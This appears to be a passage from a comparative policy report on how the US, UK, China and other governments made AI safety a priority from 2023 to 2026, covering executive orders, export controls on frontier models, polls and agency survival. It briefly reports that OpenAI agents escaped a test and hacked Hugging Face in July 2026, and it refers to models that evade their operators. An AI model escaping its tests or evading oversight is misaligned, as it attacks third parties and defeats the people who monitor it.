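Under a further clause, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens or evading its operators would not qualify unless it could also hack. The order names NIST's director but not CAISI, the only government body with two years' practice in testing frontier models. "CAISI's absence is hard to ignore," Ilona Cohen, a lawyer who had served under Barack Obama, told Axios.

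### Control without published rules

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both from the market, including Fable 5, the version it sold to the public. The models returned on 1 July. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the big question was whether the government had singled out Anthropic or adopted a policy for the whole industry.

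There were grounds to suspect that the government acted against Anthropic out of a grudge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that the model seriously frightened officials and links the action to the government's long feud with the company. But on 26 June OpenAI, which had no such feud, said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It added that this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. A grudge may explain how harshly officials treated Anthropic, but not why they also held back its main rival.

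Officials had little law to support them. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export regulations are a strained fit for a model that people use over the internet. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025. The legal site Just Security points out that the June order also doesn't invoke any statute that would permit licensing. Companies complied anyway. A developer that depends on the government for contracts, export permission and goodwill has little to gain from a slow lawsuit, even if it wins.

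In August officials finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but it stayed secret. By September the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. During this period the White House also asked laboratories to withhold new models from AISI.

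CAISI came under closer White House control. In the spring Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with Commerce. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The center had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

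Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or suppress the testers' findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the testers more standing and funding. The testers were short of money, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give them more, an unusual request from a company they examine.

### Congress and the voters in autumn 2026

In July, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests. In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that members of both parties were reviving old proposals. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, asked for a vote on their year-old bill to create a federal programme for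 evaluating advanced AI, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted developers to build in a switch that lets a person shut a system down, and Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte promoted the FRONTIER Act.

None of these bills got a vote before the elections. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not smother innovation, and the House left for a six-week recess. Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world was a "hoax" and compared it to the investigations into his dealings with Russia.

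Two weeks later Trump met company leaders at the White House and asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. Vance presented the accord as a sign that the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In a month the president had spent several hours on AI risk and made three institutional gestures, but he had not agreed to any new obligations for anyone.

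Voters, including Republicans, were more worried than their leaders. In May the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, polled Republican voters and found that 79 per cent supported government tests before release and 87 per cent supported a power to block models that threaten national security. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, since people may support safety tests simply because safety sounds good. But CSIS also concludes from polls in general that Americans want federal regulation even if it slows innovation.

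Public worry is a poor explanation for when the government acted, because opinion held steady while the government adopted AI safety as a priority, rejected it and then returned to it. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found about half of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2025.

Worry did not reliably translate into votes either. The network of committees around Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $140 million to help candidates who favour light regulation. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the network spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Bores lost his primary in June. But according to Fortune (2026), committees favouring safety rules had spent more in total by then, nearly $28 million compared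 with their opponents' $22 million, and AI companies on both sides had got very little in return across 35 elections.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide how most people voted, although voters passed more than 30 local measures against data centres. He still thinks strong federal legislation is now much more likely. Democrats are preparing many AI bills for January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hashim puts the Democrats at perhaps 56 seats, so they will need Republican support even if Trump is willing to sign. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

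### Whether policy turned

Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS argue that Mythos changed very little. The June order asks for nothing that the main developers had not already agreed with CAISI, so they think it mostly extends existing practice to more agencies. They say the cut from 90 days to 30 proves that technology executives could still delay or soften a presidential decision. They also doubt that Treasury should lead the new clearing house for software flaws, because the departments with most of the technical expertise have supporting roles.

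Others saw a reversal. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. A critic quoted on the forum LessWrong, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, thought the order was both a mistake and a fairly major win for people in the administration who worry about safety. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer from the political right says he had predicted that the order would work as compulsory licensing, and that the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes proved him correct. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion and considers Biden's requirements small by comparison.

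CSIS was right that the order is weaker on paper than Biden's, which at least required reports. But it was wrong about the policy, because its analysis of the text could not account for what Commerce did to Anthropic ten days later. By delaying one leading model and forcing another off the market, the Trump administration has exercised more practical influence over frontier AI than the Biden administration ever did. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions in place of stated rules, which seems the most accurate account.

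How much of this was AI safety is less clear, because the interventions concerned hacking and access by foreigners, and the president dismissed loss of control as a hoax. An administration can take a great deal of power over AI models while caring about only one of the ways they can do harm. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, plausibly argues that any compulsory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous ability as its foundation. A later Congress could extend the benchmark to biology and loss of control without starting again.

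### Why Mythos and not the earlier warnings

Trump's second term offers several alarms to compare under one president.

| Date | Alarm | Main danger | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards in case new models help users make biological weapons | Biological misuse | Testing work for CAISI in a general plan |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that Chinese state hackers used its Claude model in attacks | Cyberattack | No testing scheme; an order against state AI laws in December |
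| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos | Cyberattack | Testing agreements, the June order, control over releases |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents escape a test and hack Hugging Face | Loss of control | Framework completed on its existing timetable |
| September 2026 | Laboratory staff warn of existential risk | Loss of control | "Hoax" post, voluntary accord, Super Intelligence Force |

The attacks of November 2025 and July 2026 moved governments less than Mythos did, even though Mythos had attacked nobody, so alarm alone does not explain the response. The response also does not follow the scale of the danger, since the threats with the worst possible outcomes produced the fewest commitments.

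Mythos differed from the other alarms in who felt responsible for it. A tool that could break into any bank's software was a problem for the treasury secretary, who had influence with the president and was getting calls from the banks. Nobody of similar rank in Trump's government considered it their job to deal with a model that evades its operators. The state-apparatus explanation, which fits China well, is therefore needed here too. Mythos created the urgency, but existing departments chose to address the part of the danger they knew how to handle.

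Sacks could accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable rules, but the accusation was less convincing when the company was refusing to sell its best product and a competitor's model showed nearly the same abilities. Officials also had a proposal ready, in Kingdon's sense. CAISI had been making agreements with developers since 2024, when it was still Biden's institute, and the June order copied that arrangement on a larger scale. Trump's officials could copy it without conceding that Biden had been right, because they were now talking about cyber defence.

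Sacks left the White House in late March and Mythos appeared within weeks, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the model from the effect of his absence. The events of May and June help somewhat in telling the two apart. Sacks still had enough influence from outside the White House to stop a signing ceremony on the day it was scheduled, yet twelve days later Trump signed nearly the same text. Bessent's side had lost the argument about regulation but still faced a lasting problem, because OpenAI had a similar model and the next one was coming.

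## How well each explanation fits all the countries

Accounting for American policy in 2026 takes two explanations, because Mythos created the urgency and existing departments chose the response. Policy in most other countries is also hard to account for with only one. Each explanation looks strongest in the states it was based on, so a fair test applies all six to the same fourteen governments and records any failures.

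### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Who acts | When | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | States where advocates with a ready proposal reach a willing leader | Soon after they persuade the leader | A new expert body, close to the leader, aimed at severe risks |
| Industry | States whose own AI companies would lose little | When foreign companies bear the cost | Voluntary testing where domestic companies lead; delays and exemptions where they lag |
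| Imitation | States whose peers have acted | Around summits and network meetings | A small institute with borrowed tasks, and no law |
| State-apparatus | States with strong bodies for security, standards or control of information | When a danger resembles those the bodies already handle | New duties for old bodies, familiar risks first |
| Development | Rich states with a secure place in the industry | Once income or position improves | Elsewhere, computing power and access come first |
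| Events | Every state exposed to the danger | Within months of an alarm | Measures aimed at the danger that caused the alarm |

The next table compares these predictions with each government's record from early 2023 to December 2026. A "hit" means the explanation correctly predicts whether the state acted on severe risk, and also the timing or form of what it did. "Part" means it gets only some of this right. A "miss" means the state did the opposite of what the explanation predicts, or acted without the supposed cause. "None" means the state had neither the cause nor a safety policy, which fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it.

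| | Network | Industry | Imitation | State-apparatus | Development | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Hit | Part | Miss | Part | Part | Part |
| US | Part | Part | Miss | Hit | Miss | Part |
| China | Part | Miss | Part | Hit | Miss | Part |
| France | Miss | Hit | Part | Hit | Part | Miss |
| Germany | None | Part | Miss | Unclear | Part | Miss |
| EU | Part | Hit | Miss | Part | Part | Part |
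| Japan | Miss | Part | Hit | Part | Part | Miss |
| South Korea | Miss | Part | Part | Part | Part | Miss |
| Singapore | Miss | Part | Part | Hit | Part | Miss |
| Canada | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Miss |
| Australia | Miss | Part | Hit | Part | Part | Miss |
| India | Part | Part | Part | Part | Hit | Part |
| Brazil | Hit | Part | None | Part | Part | Miss |
| UAE | None | Hit | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss |

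The state-apparatus explanation has four hits, the industry explanation three, and the events explanation none. But a hit is weak evidence if it comes from a state that inspired the explanation. Without such hits, the imitation and development explanations have none left. The network explanation still has Brazil, where rights lawyers had a draft ready and the Senate passed a rights bill. The industry explanation still has the UAE, and the state-apparatus explanation still has the United States, France and Singapore.

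The state-apparatus explanation succeeds partly because it is hard to refute, since every government has some agency that can take on a new task. The development explanation has a similar weakness. It fits the UAE only because it covers a country's position in the industry as well as its income. The events explanation is the easiest to refute because it predicts that alarms will prompt every state that hears them to act, and it fails in nine cases.

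### Two rows in full

South Korea announced its AI safety institute at the summit it hosted in May 2024, and a law binding frontier developers took effect in January 2026. Yoon had no circle of advisers like Sunak's, so the network explanation doesn't fit. The imitation explanation fits partly, because it accounts for the institute and its date but not for the law, which no summit required. The industry explanation predicts that a country trying to catch up will resist duties on developers. South Korea imposed them, but the institute's director promised to help Korean companies compete abroad, so this explanation also fits partly.

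The state-apparatus explanation fits partly, because the government put the institute in an existing state laboratory, but that laboratory does research and has little to do with security. The development explanation fits in that a rich country acted, but one would expect a president who chairs an AI committee mainly for growth to be slow to legislate. The events explanation does not fit, since no alarm preceded the institute and the law came before Mythos. None of the explanations in the row accounts well for the law. The EU's example is an obvious candidate, but copying a law from Brussels is different from founding an institute for a summit.

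India is the best case for the development explanation. Its government put adoption, computing power and Indian languages first and gave safety about 0.2 per cent of its AI mission's planned budget. The fit could be called only partial, because in October 2026 the IT minister promised legislation even though India was no richer than before. It still counts as a full fit here because the promise had produced no document by December.

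The other five marks in India's row are parts:

- Network: advocates of an institute got a hearing, but the ministry that promotes AI decided its form.
- Industry: India kept its guidelines voluntary while it subsidised its own models, then changed direction without any change in its industry.
- Imitation: the government announced the institute just before the Paris summit but gave it an unusual structure and mostly ethical projects.
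- State-apparatus: India's first firm interest in a frontier model concerned critical infrastructure, a familiar problem, but the lead stayed with the IT ministry.
- Events: talks about access to Mythos followed its announcement by three months, while the promised consultation paper was mainly about deepfakes.

### Four disagreements and four pairs of countries

Singapore and the UAE offer the best comparison for testing whether a state needs a frontier laboratory at home to make AI safety a priority. Both are small, rich and dependent on American technology, and researchers in both work on safety. *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from Zeng Yi's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, puts safety at 9.1 per cent of Singapore's AI publications and 7.7 per cent of the UAE's, two of the three highest shares among 40 countries. The UAE has the more ambitious developers, yet only Singapore,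 whose regulator had been publishing AI guidance since 2019, founded an AI safety institute. A state can therefore found one without a frontier laboratory, and having ambitious developers does not ensure that it will. Sunak's access to Demis Hassabis suggests that a laboratory does help a government that already wants to act.

Britain and Canada are the closest pair for testing whether advocates can succeed without a willing leader. They have similar systems of government, and Canada's worried scientists were at least as eminent as Britain's. Sunak gave the subject his own time, while Trudeau included an institute in a much larger package for computing power. Canada's institute ended up with a small budget and a research role. But Canada's best-known advocates were scientists, none as practised in government as Henry de Zoete, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the leader's interest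 from that of the advocates' skill. In Japan, Kishida took an interest without a comparable network of advocates behind him, and the result was an institute that mostly writes guides for companies.

Academics with a public platform don't always emphasize severe risks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a hand-coded study of opinion pieces and other argumentative texts in Sweden, found that academics led the debate more than politicians did. Short-term risks received more attention after ChatGPT's release, but long-term risks barely appeared.

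Comparing France and Germany is the closest available test of whether governments would have founded institutes without summits. Both are EU members that signed the Seoul statement and had a national champion to protect. France founded INESIA just before it hosted a summit, while Germany hosted none and announced no institute. But Germany was in the middle of an election campaign then, and France had already started work on evaluation. *Global Index for AI Safety* dates a French evaluation centre to 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, when Inria and the national testing laboratory signed an agreement. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which compares the early institutes' functions and funding, listed that centre as a possible new trend. Without summits, France would probably still have tested models, but perhaps not through an institute that answers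 to its defence secretariat.

If governments had opened AI safety institutes only because it was fashionable, they should have closed them when the fashion changed. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the G7's 2025 statement on AI, issued in Canada, does not contain the word "safety". Canada had opened its institute seven months before that statement, and the institute was still writing guidance for the international network in July 2026.

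Comparing Britain with the United States helps test whether an alarming event leads to action without a prepared proposal. Both countries had had a testing body since November 2023, and both learned in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Britain's institute had studied loss of control from the start, and ministers already had a cyber security bill, which they amended in October. The American testing framework covered only cyberattacks, and officials finished it on the existing timetable. Congress did have a proposal, the year-old bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, but did not vote on it. An alarming event therefore needs both a prepared proposal and a politician willing to act on it. Burnham took loss of control seriously while Trump called it a hoax, so the two countries differed in their leaders as well as their preparations.

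### Counting strategies and speeches

Counts would be better evidence than paired judgements, but no published study seems to have coded national strategies or parliamentary debates across many countries for language about severe risks. The closest studies measure other things.

For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies in 205 countries and coded the 74 they could obtain in English. Support for research appears in 71 strategies, ethical use in 68 and the ambition to lead in AI in 59. Human rights is a goal in 23 and national security in 15. Their list of themes, which they built by reading the strategies, has no code for severe risk, and they suggest adding safety frameworks in future work.

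The low figure for national security counts somewhat against the state-apparatus explanation, although Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments may cover security in separate documents. Their yearly totals also show that 51 of the 74 strategies came out before 2023, so the lack of discussion of catastrophe partly reflects when the strategies were written.

African governments offer a wider test of the development explanation. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 13 national strategies, the African Union's, and 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. All 13 countries strongly emphasized development. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in two, Nigeria and Morocco, and low in six. Most of this attention went to disinformation, privacy and bias, and very little to longer-term dangers such as concentrated power or systems with aims of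 their own.

So far this fits the idea that safety is a luxury good, which governments pursue once they have met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation is incomplete, because disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm in Africa and because technology companies influence what governments treat as urgent. Their ratings also don't follow income. Egypt's strategy scores low, while the strategies of Ethiopia and Rwanda, which are much poorer, score medium to high. The ratings also vary by document. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI," and the country's speeches rate low even though its strategy does not.

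Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* clusters national strategies on eight themes, and its groups also mix rich and poor countries. One group includes the UAE, Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica and Malawi, whose strategies touch only lightly on every theme.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 parliamentary speeches from 33 countries between 2023 and 2026 and used a language model to code those about AI and work. Speakers raised both AI in general and its effects on work more often over the period, but even in 2026 fewer than 1 per cent of speeches dealt with AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 per cent were about investment and adoption and 21.8 per cent about regulation or restriction. Government parties talked more about opportunity and opposition parties more about threat, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for ideology,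 country and year. The study is about jobs, so applying this result to catastrophic risk is a guess. If it does apply, Sunak's decision to warn of catastrophic risk while in government was unusual.

American legislators' language gives some support to the industry explanation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses repeatedly called AI's development unavoidable. An Nvidia executive said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But the shared image is weak evidence of influence, because it was common everywhere.

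*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compared five language models with six human reviewers, then used the model it selected to classify more than 950 governance documents by risk. The documents most often covered governance failures, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. The preliminary findings rank risks and sectors, but the same method could now be used to rank countries, which would provide the missing study.

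Indexes are of limited use for comparing how much priority states give AI safety. *Global Index for AI Safety* scores the United States 76.0, Britain 74.6 and China 72.7, against 27.5 for India, 26.4 for the UAE and 26.0 for Brazil. The totals include cybersecurity, publications and patents, so they measure capacity more than priority, and the United States ranks first without an unqualified yes on any of the four signs. The index also marks government planning for existential risk as absent in all 40 countries. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven governments against 15 policies for gathering evidence about AI risks and found substantial gaps in all seven, including Britain, China and the EU. It also argues that a government that insists on proof of harm before it acts will tend to neglect dangers that have no precedent, which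 bears on the events explanation.

### Public concern

If voters drove policy, the most worried countries would have done the most. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, with separate samples in the United States. The results cover ten of the fourteen countries. The last column counts how many of the four signs of priority each country shows without qualification.

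| | More concerned than excited about AI | Signs of priority |
|---|---|---|
| US | 50% | 0 |
| Australia | 49% | 1 |
| Brazil | 48% | 0 |
| Canada | 45% | 1 |
| UK | 39% | 3 |
| France | 35% | 1 |
| Germany | 29% | 1 |
| Japan | 28% | 1 |
| India | 19% | 0 |
| South Korea | 16% | 2 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, which is effectively zero with only ten countries. South Korea, for example, has the least worried public but also one of the few laws on frontier developers. Trust in national regulation may further weaken the pressure on governments. In the same survey, 89 per cent of Indians but only 44 per cent of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

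Poll results on AI vary with the question asked. Pew asked about AI in daily life, while a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, reported by GZERO Media (2026), asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Brazilians were among the most optimistic in this poll, though nearly half had told Pew they were mainly concerned. Many respondents described AI taking control as a major source of anxiety.

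Survey evidence on catastrophic risk is patchy. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of surveys, has 13 questions from ten countries on extinction or catastrophic risk, with average agreement of 49.2 per cent. Across 12 questions on superintelligence and loss of control, average agreement is 61.6 per cent. These averages combine differently worded questions, so they can't be used to rank countries.

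People can also worry about AI without treating it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27 per cent thought that extinction from AI was likely and 6 per cent named AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Opinion has been steady outside the United States too. Ipsos (2026), which surveys 32 countries, found that attitudes had barely shifted since a jump between 2022 and 2023, around the time of ChatGPT's release. Public worry may help to explain why governments took up AI in 2023, but not why they then responded differently.

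### Few cases and interested witnesses

Fourteen governments are too few to separate six causes. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six governance arrangements, including the British institute. Rost warns that six cases can show patterns but not causes, and that another analyst might rate them differently. Both warnings apply to the judgments above about which predictions held, and hindsight also makes it easy to find a prediction that fits.

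The proposed causes also occur together. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia are all rich and friendly with the United States, and all have capable technical agencies and took part in the Seoul summit, so comparing them with each other can't show which of these factors mattered. The cases also aren't independent, which comparative researchers call Galton's problem. British officials helped other governments set up their institutes, so ten foreign bodies like AISI represent far fewer than ten separate decisions.

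Language barriers also limit the evidence. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies that were not in English, and Rost left out China because he could not assess its regulations in Chinese. Careful translation takes time and money. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of Gulf strategies, used professional translators and had the texts translated back as a check.

Much of the best testimony comes from people with a stake in the subject, including Clifford, GovAI's researchers and Concordia AI. Zeng Yi, whose group scores governments on AI safety, has spent years urging them to take it up. Official records could help check these accounts, but Britain normally releases its cabinet papers after 20 years, so those from 2023 are not due for release until the 2040s.

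## What happens when the government changes

The British cabinet papers of 2023 are still closed, but historians can already study what happened to AI safety when leaders changed. Britain, the United States, Canada and South Korea have all changed leaders since founding their AI safety institutes, and Britain has done so twice. Each new leader inherited an institute, a budget and a set of promises. AI safety remains a full priority if its budget, staff, powers and share of the leader's time all survive the change, but a government can easily keep some of these and drop the rest.

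### How long agencies and programmes last

Governments close agencies more often than political scientists once thought. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman compared the American agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended, but his method missed every agency that had opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this gap by following 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 per cent, had ended.

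Lewis then estimated what changed an agency's yearly risk, meaning its chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then.

| Condition | Effect on the yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half the risk of an agency created by executive action |
| The president's party differs from the one in office when the agency began | About 67 per cent higher |
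| One party holds the presidency and Congress | About double |
| The country is at war | About two and a half times as high |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | Slightly lower, but possibly no effect at all |

A statute protects an agency because closing a body that Congress created usually takes another vote, whereas a president can cancel an executive action alone. An agency's risk of being closed more than tripled when control of the whole government had passed from one party to the other. In *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) found that agencies lasted longer if Congress had insulated them from the president's control. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency opens.

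These results apply only loosely to safety institutes. Lewis left out research institutions and small offices, so his data would probably not have included a unit like the American testing body. He also did not count an agency as ended if it was only renamed or moved intact to another department. By that rule, none of the institutes in the four countries has ended, so any losses must be in their work or influence.

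Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003. They tracked programmes instead of agencies because a government can close an agency and hand its work to another. They found that programmes were more at risk once the balance of parties in Congress had shifted. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that by their estimate a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would end or change within a decade.

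*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) covers reforms to taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, pollution permits, welfare and government purchasing. Most of them weakened after enactment, often without being repealed. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports that Patashnik uses the word "smothering" for cases where a reform stays on the books while new policies defeat its purpose. Airline deregulation lasted because it destroyed the interests that might have reversed it. Congress closed the agency that had run the old system, some airlines that had depended on that system went bankrupt, and new airlines invested in routes that made sense only under the new rules.

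To survive a change of government, a reform also needs people who would object to losing it. Lyndon Johnson correctly expected older Americans to defend Medicare once they had it, as Patashnik and Zelizer describe. A 1988 extension of Medicare required them to pay premiums immediately for benefits that would come later, and Congress repealed it after they protested, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. AI safety policy has a similar problem, because developers and taxpayers pay now for the prevention of harms that the public will not see if the policy works.

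In Britain, by contrast, a change of governing party did not raise the risk of closure for arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 of these bodies between 1985 and 2008. Regulators lasted longer than other bodies, and so did those with a more substantial legal form. James, Petrovsky and colleagues, in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied executive agencies, which carry out tasks for a department, from 1989 to 2012. They found that ministers distinguished themselves by closing agencies that previous ministers had created. Meeting performance targets did not protect an agency from closure, but agencies that relied less on the government budget were somewhat safer.

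### Six possible predictors

Together with the history of the institutes so far, this research suggests six things that might help AI safety survive a new leader:

- a legal basis, so that a successor needs a vote in the legislature to end it;
- its own budget, ideally fixed for several years;
- no partisan label, so that a successor can adopt it without embarrassment;
- dependent constituencies, meaning companies, professions or voters who would lose something if it ended;
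- usefulness to the security services, which keep their influence under every government;
- staff who stay and can explain the work to new ministers.

The American research most strongly supports legal basis and party as predictors, and only weakly supports a separate budget. The evidence for the last two predictors comes mainly from the British and American institutes themselves. Lewis's finding on war counts somewhat against the idea that security work protects an agency, since presidents used wars to rearrange the bureaucracy.

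### Britain, July 2024

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak. Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the promise in vaguer terms.

Starmer kept the institute and many of the people around it. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. Matt Clifford, who had negotiated for Sunak before Bletchley, wrote the new government's plan for AI and growth, which recommended expanding AISI in January 2025. Labour did not keep all of Sunak's AI programmes. In August 2024 ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government had never funded them. AISI was much cheaper, already had staff and results, and kept its funding.

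In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year. His bill was meant to make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body. On Greasley and Hanretty's evidence, that status could have made the institute harder to close, depending on the legal form ministers chose.

The British government never introduced its AI bill. Trump's return made ministers wary of a law that would affect almost only American companies, and Starmer wanted those companies to invest in Britain. He said in January 2025 that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. Ministers then discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which made agreement harder because musicians and AI companies were already fighting over it. When Starmer left office in July 2026, AISI still depended on the voluntary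 arrangement Sunak had made with the companies.

The change of party did not harm AISI, but gave it no new power. Starmer had focused on data centres, public services and growth. Legislation was the part of Labour's policy that went beyond Sunak's, and the only part the companies had reason to resist.

### Britain, July 2026

Andy Burnham, also from the Labour Party, succeeded Starmer in July 2026. He abolished the science department, which had housed AISI from the start, and created a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI could easily have ended up there, under ministers whose main job is to help companies grow, like its counterparts in Japan and Canada.

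Burnham moved responsibility for AISI to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that it would pass to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would attend cabinet and lead a new AI Taskforce in the same office. The Taskforce's chair, Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who helped to set up the Vaccine Taskforce, would report directly to Burnham.

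Sunak had borrowed the same model in 2023, but Burnham's taskforce had a different remit, which was to transform public services and spread growth. The announcement mentioned AISI in only one sentence, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Burnham took office intending to make loss of control a priority.

Several people provided continuity. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had also advised Starmer on AI and stayed to advise Burnham. In September she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons but became AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete, who had advised Starmer's Conservative predecessor, Sunak, was by then one of AISI's directors.

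### Seventeen days without new models

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them. The stated reason was that American systems had to be secure before foreign partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies".

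The request had no legal force, but the companies did not object. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Anthropic then limited AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, so the White House may not be the only reason for AISI's reduced access.

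The White House withdrew the request after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, interpreted the reversal as a softening of the American position on international safety work (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight because the British government was about to press for international regulation.

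On 12 October Narayan gave the speech that Butcher was expecting. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* he compared AISI's work to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is less flattering to AISI than he intended, because the inspectors of 1833 had a legal right to enter a mill, while AISI, with more than a hundred technical experts, had just lost access to new models at a foreign government's request.

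Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government tabled a clause on AI incidents as an amendment to a cyber security bill inherited from Starmer. Ministers may already have been planning the clause, so the dispute is at most a plausible reason for its timing.

Research on agency survival covers domestic changes of government, but AISI's most serious interruption came from the US government. A British statute would make such interruptions less likely only if companies valued the British market enough to disobey the White House.

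### The letter, the compact and the money

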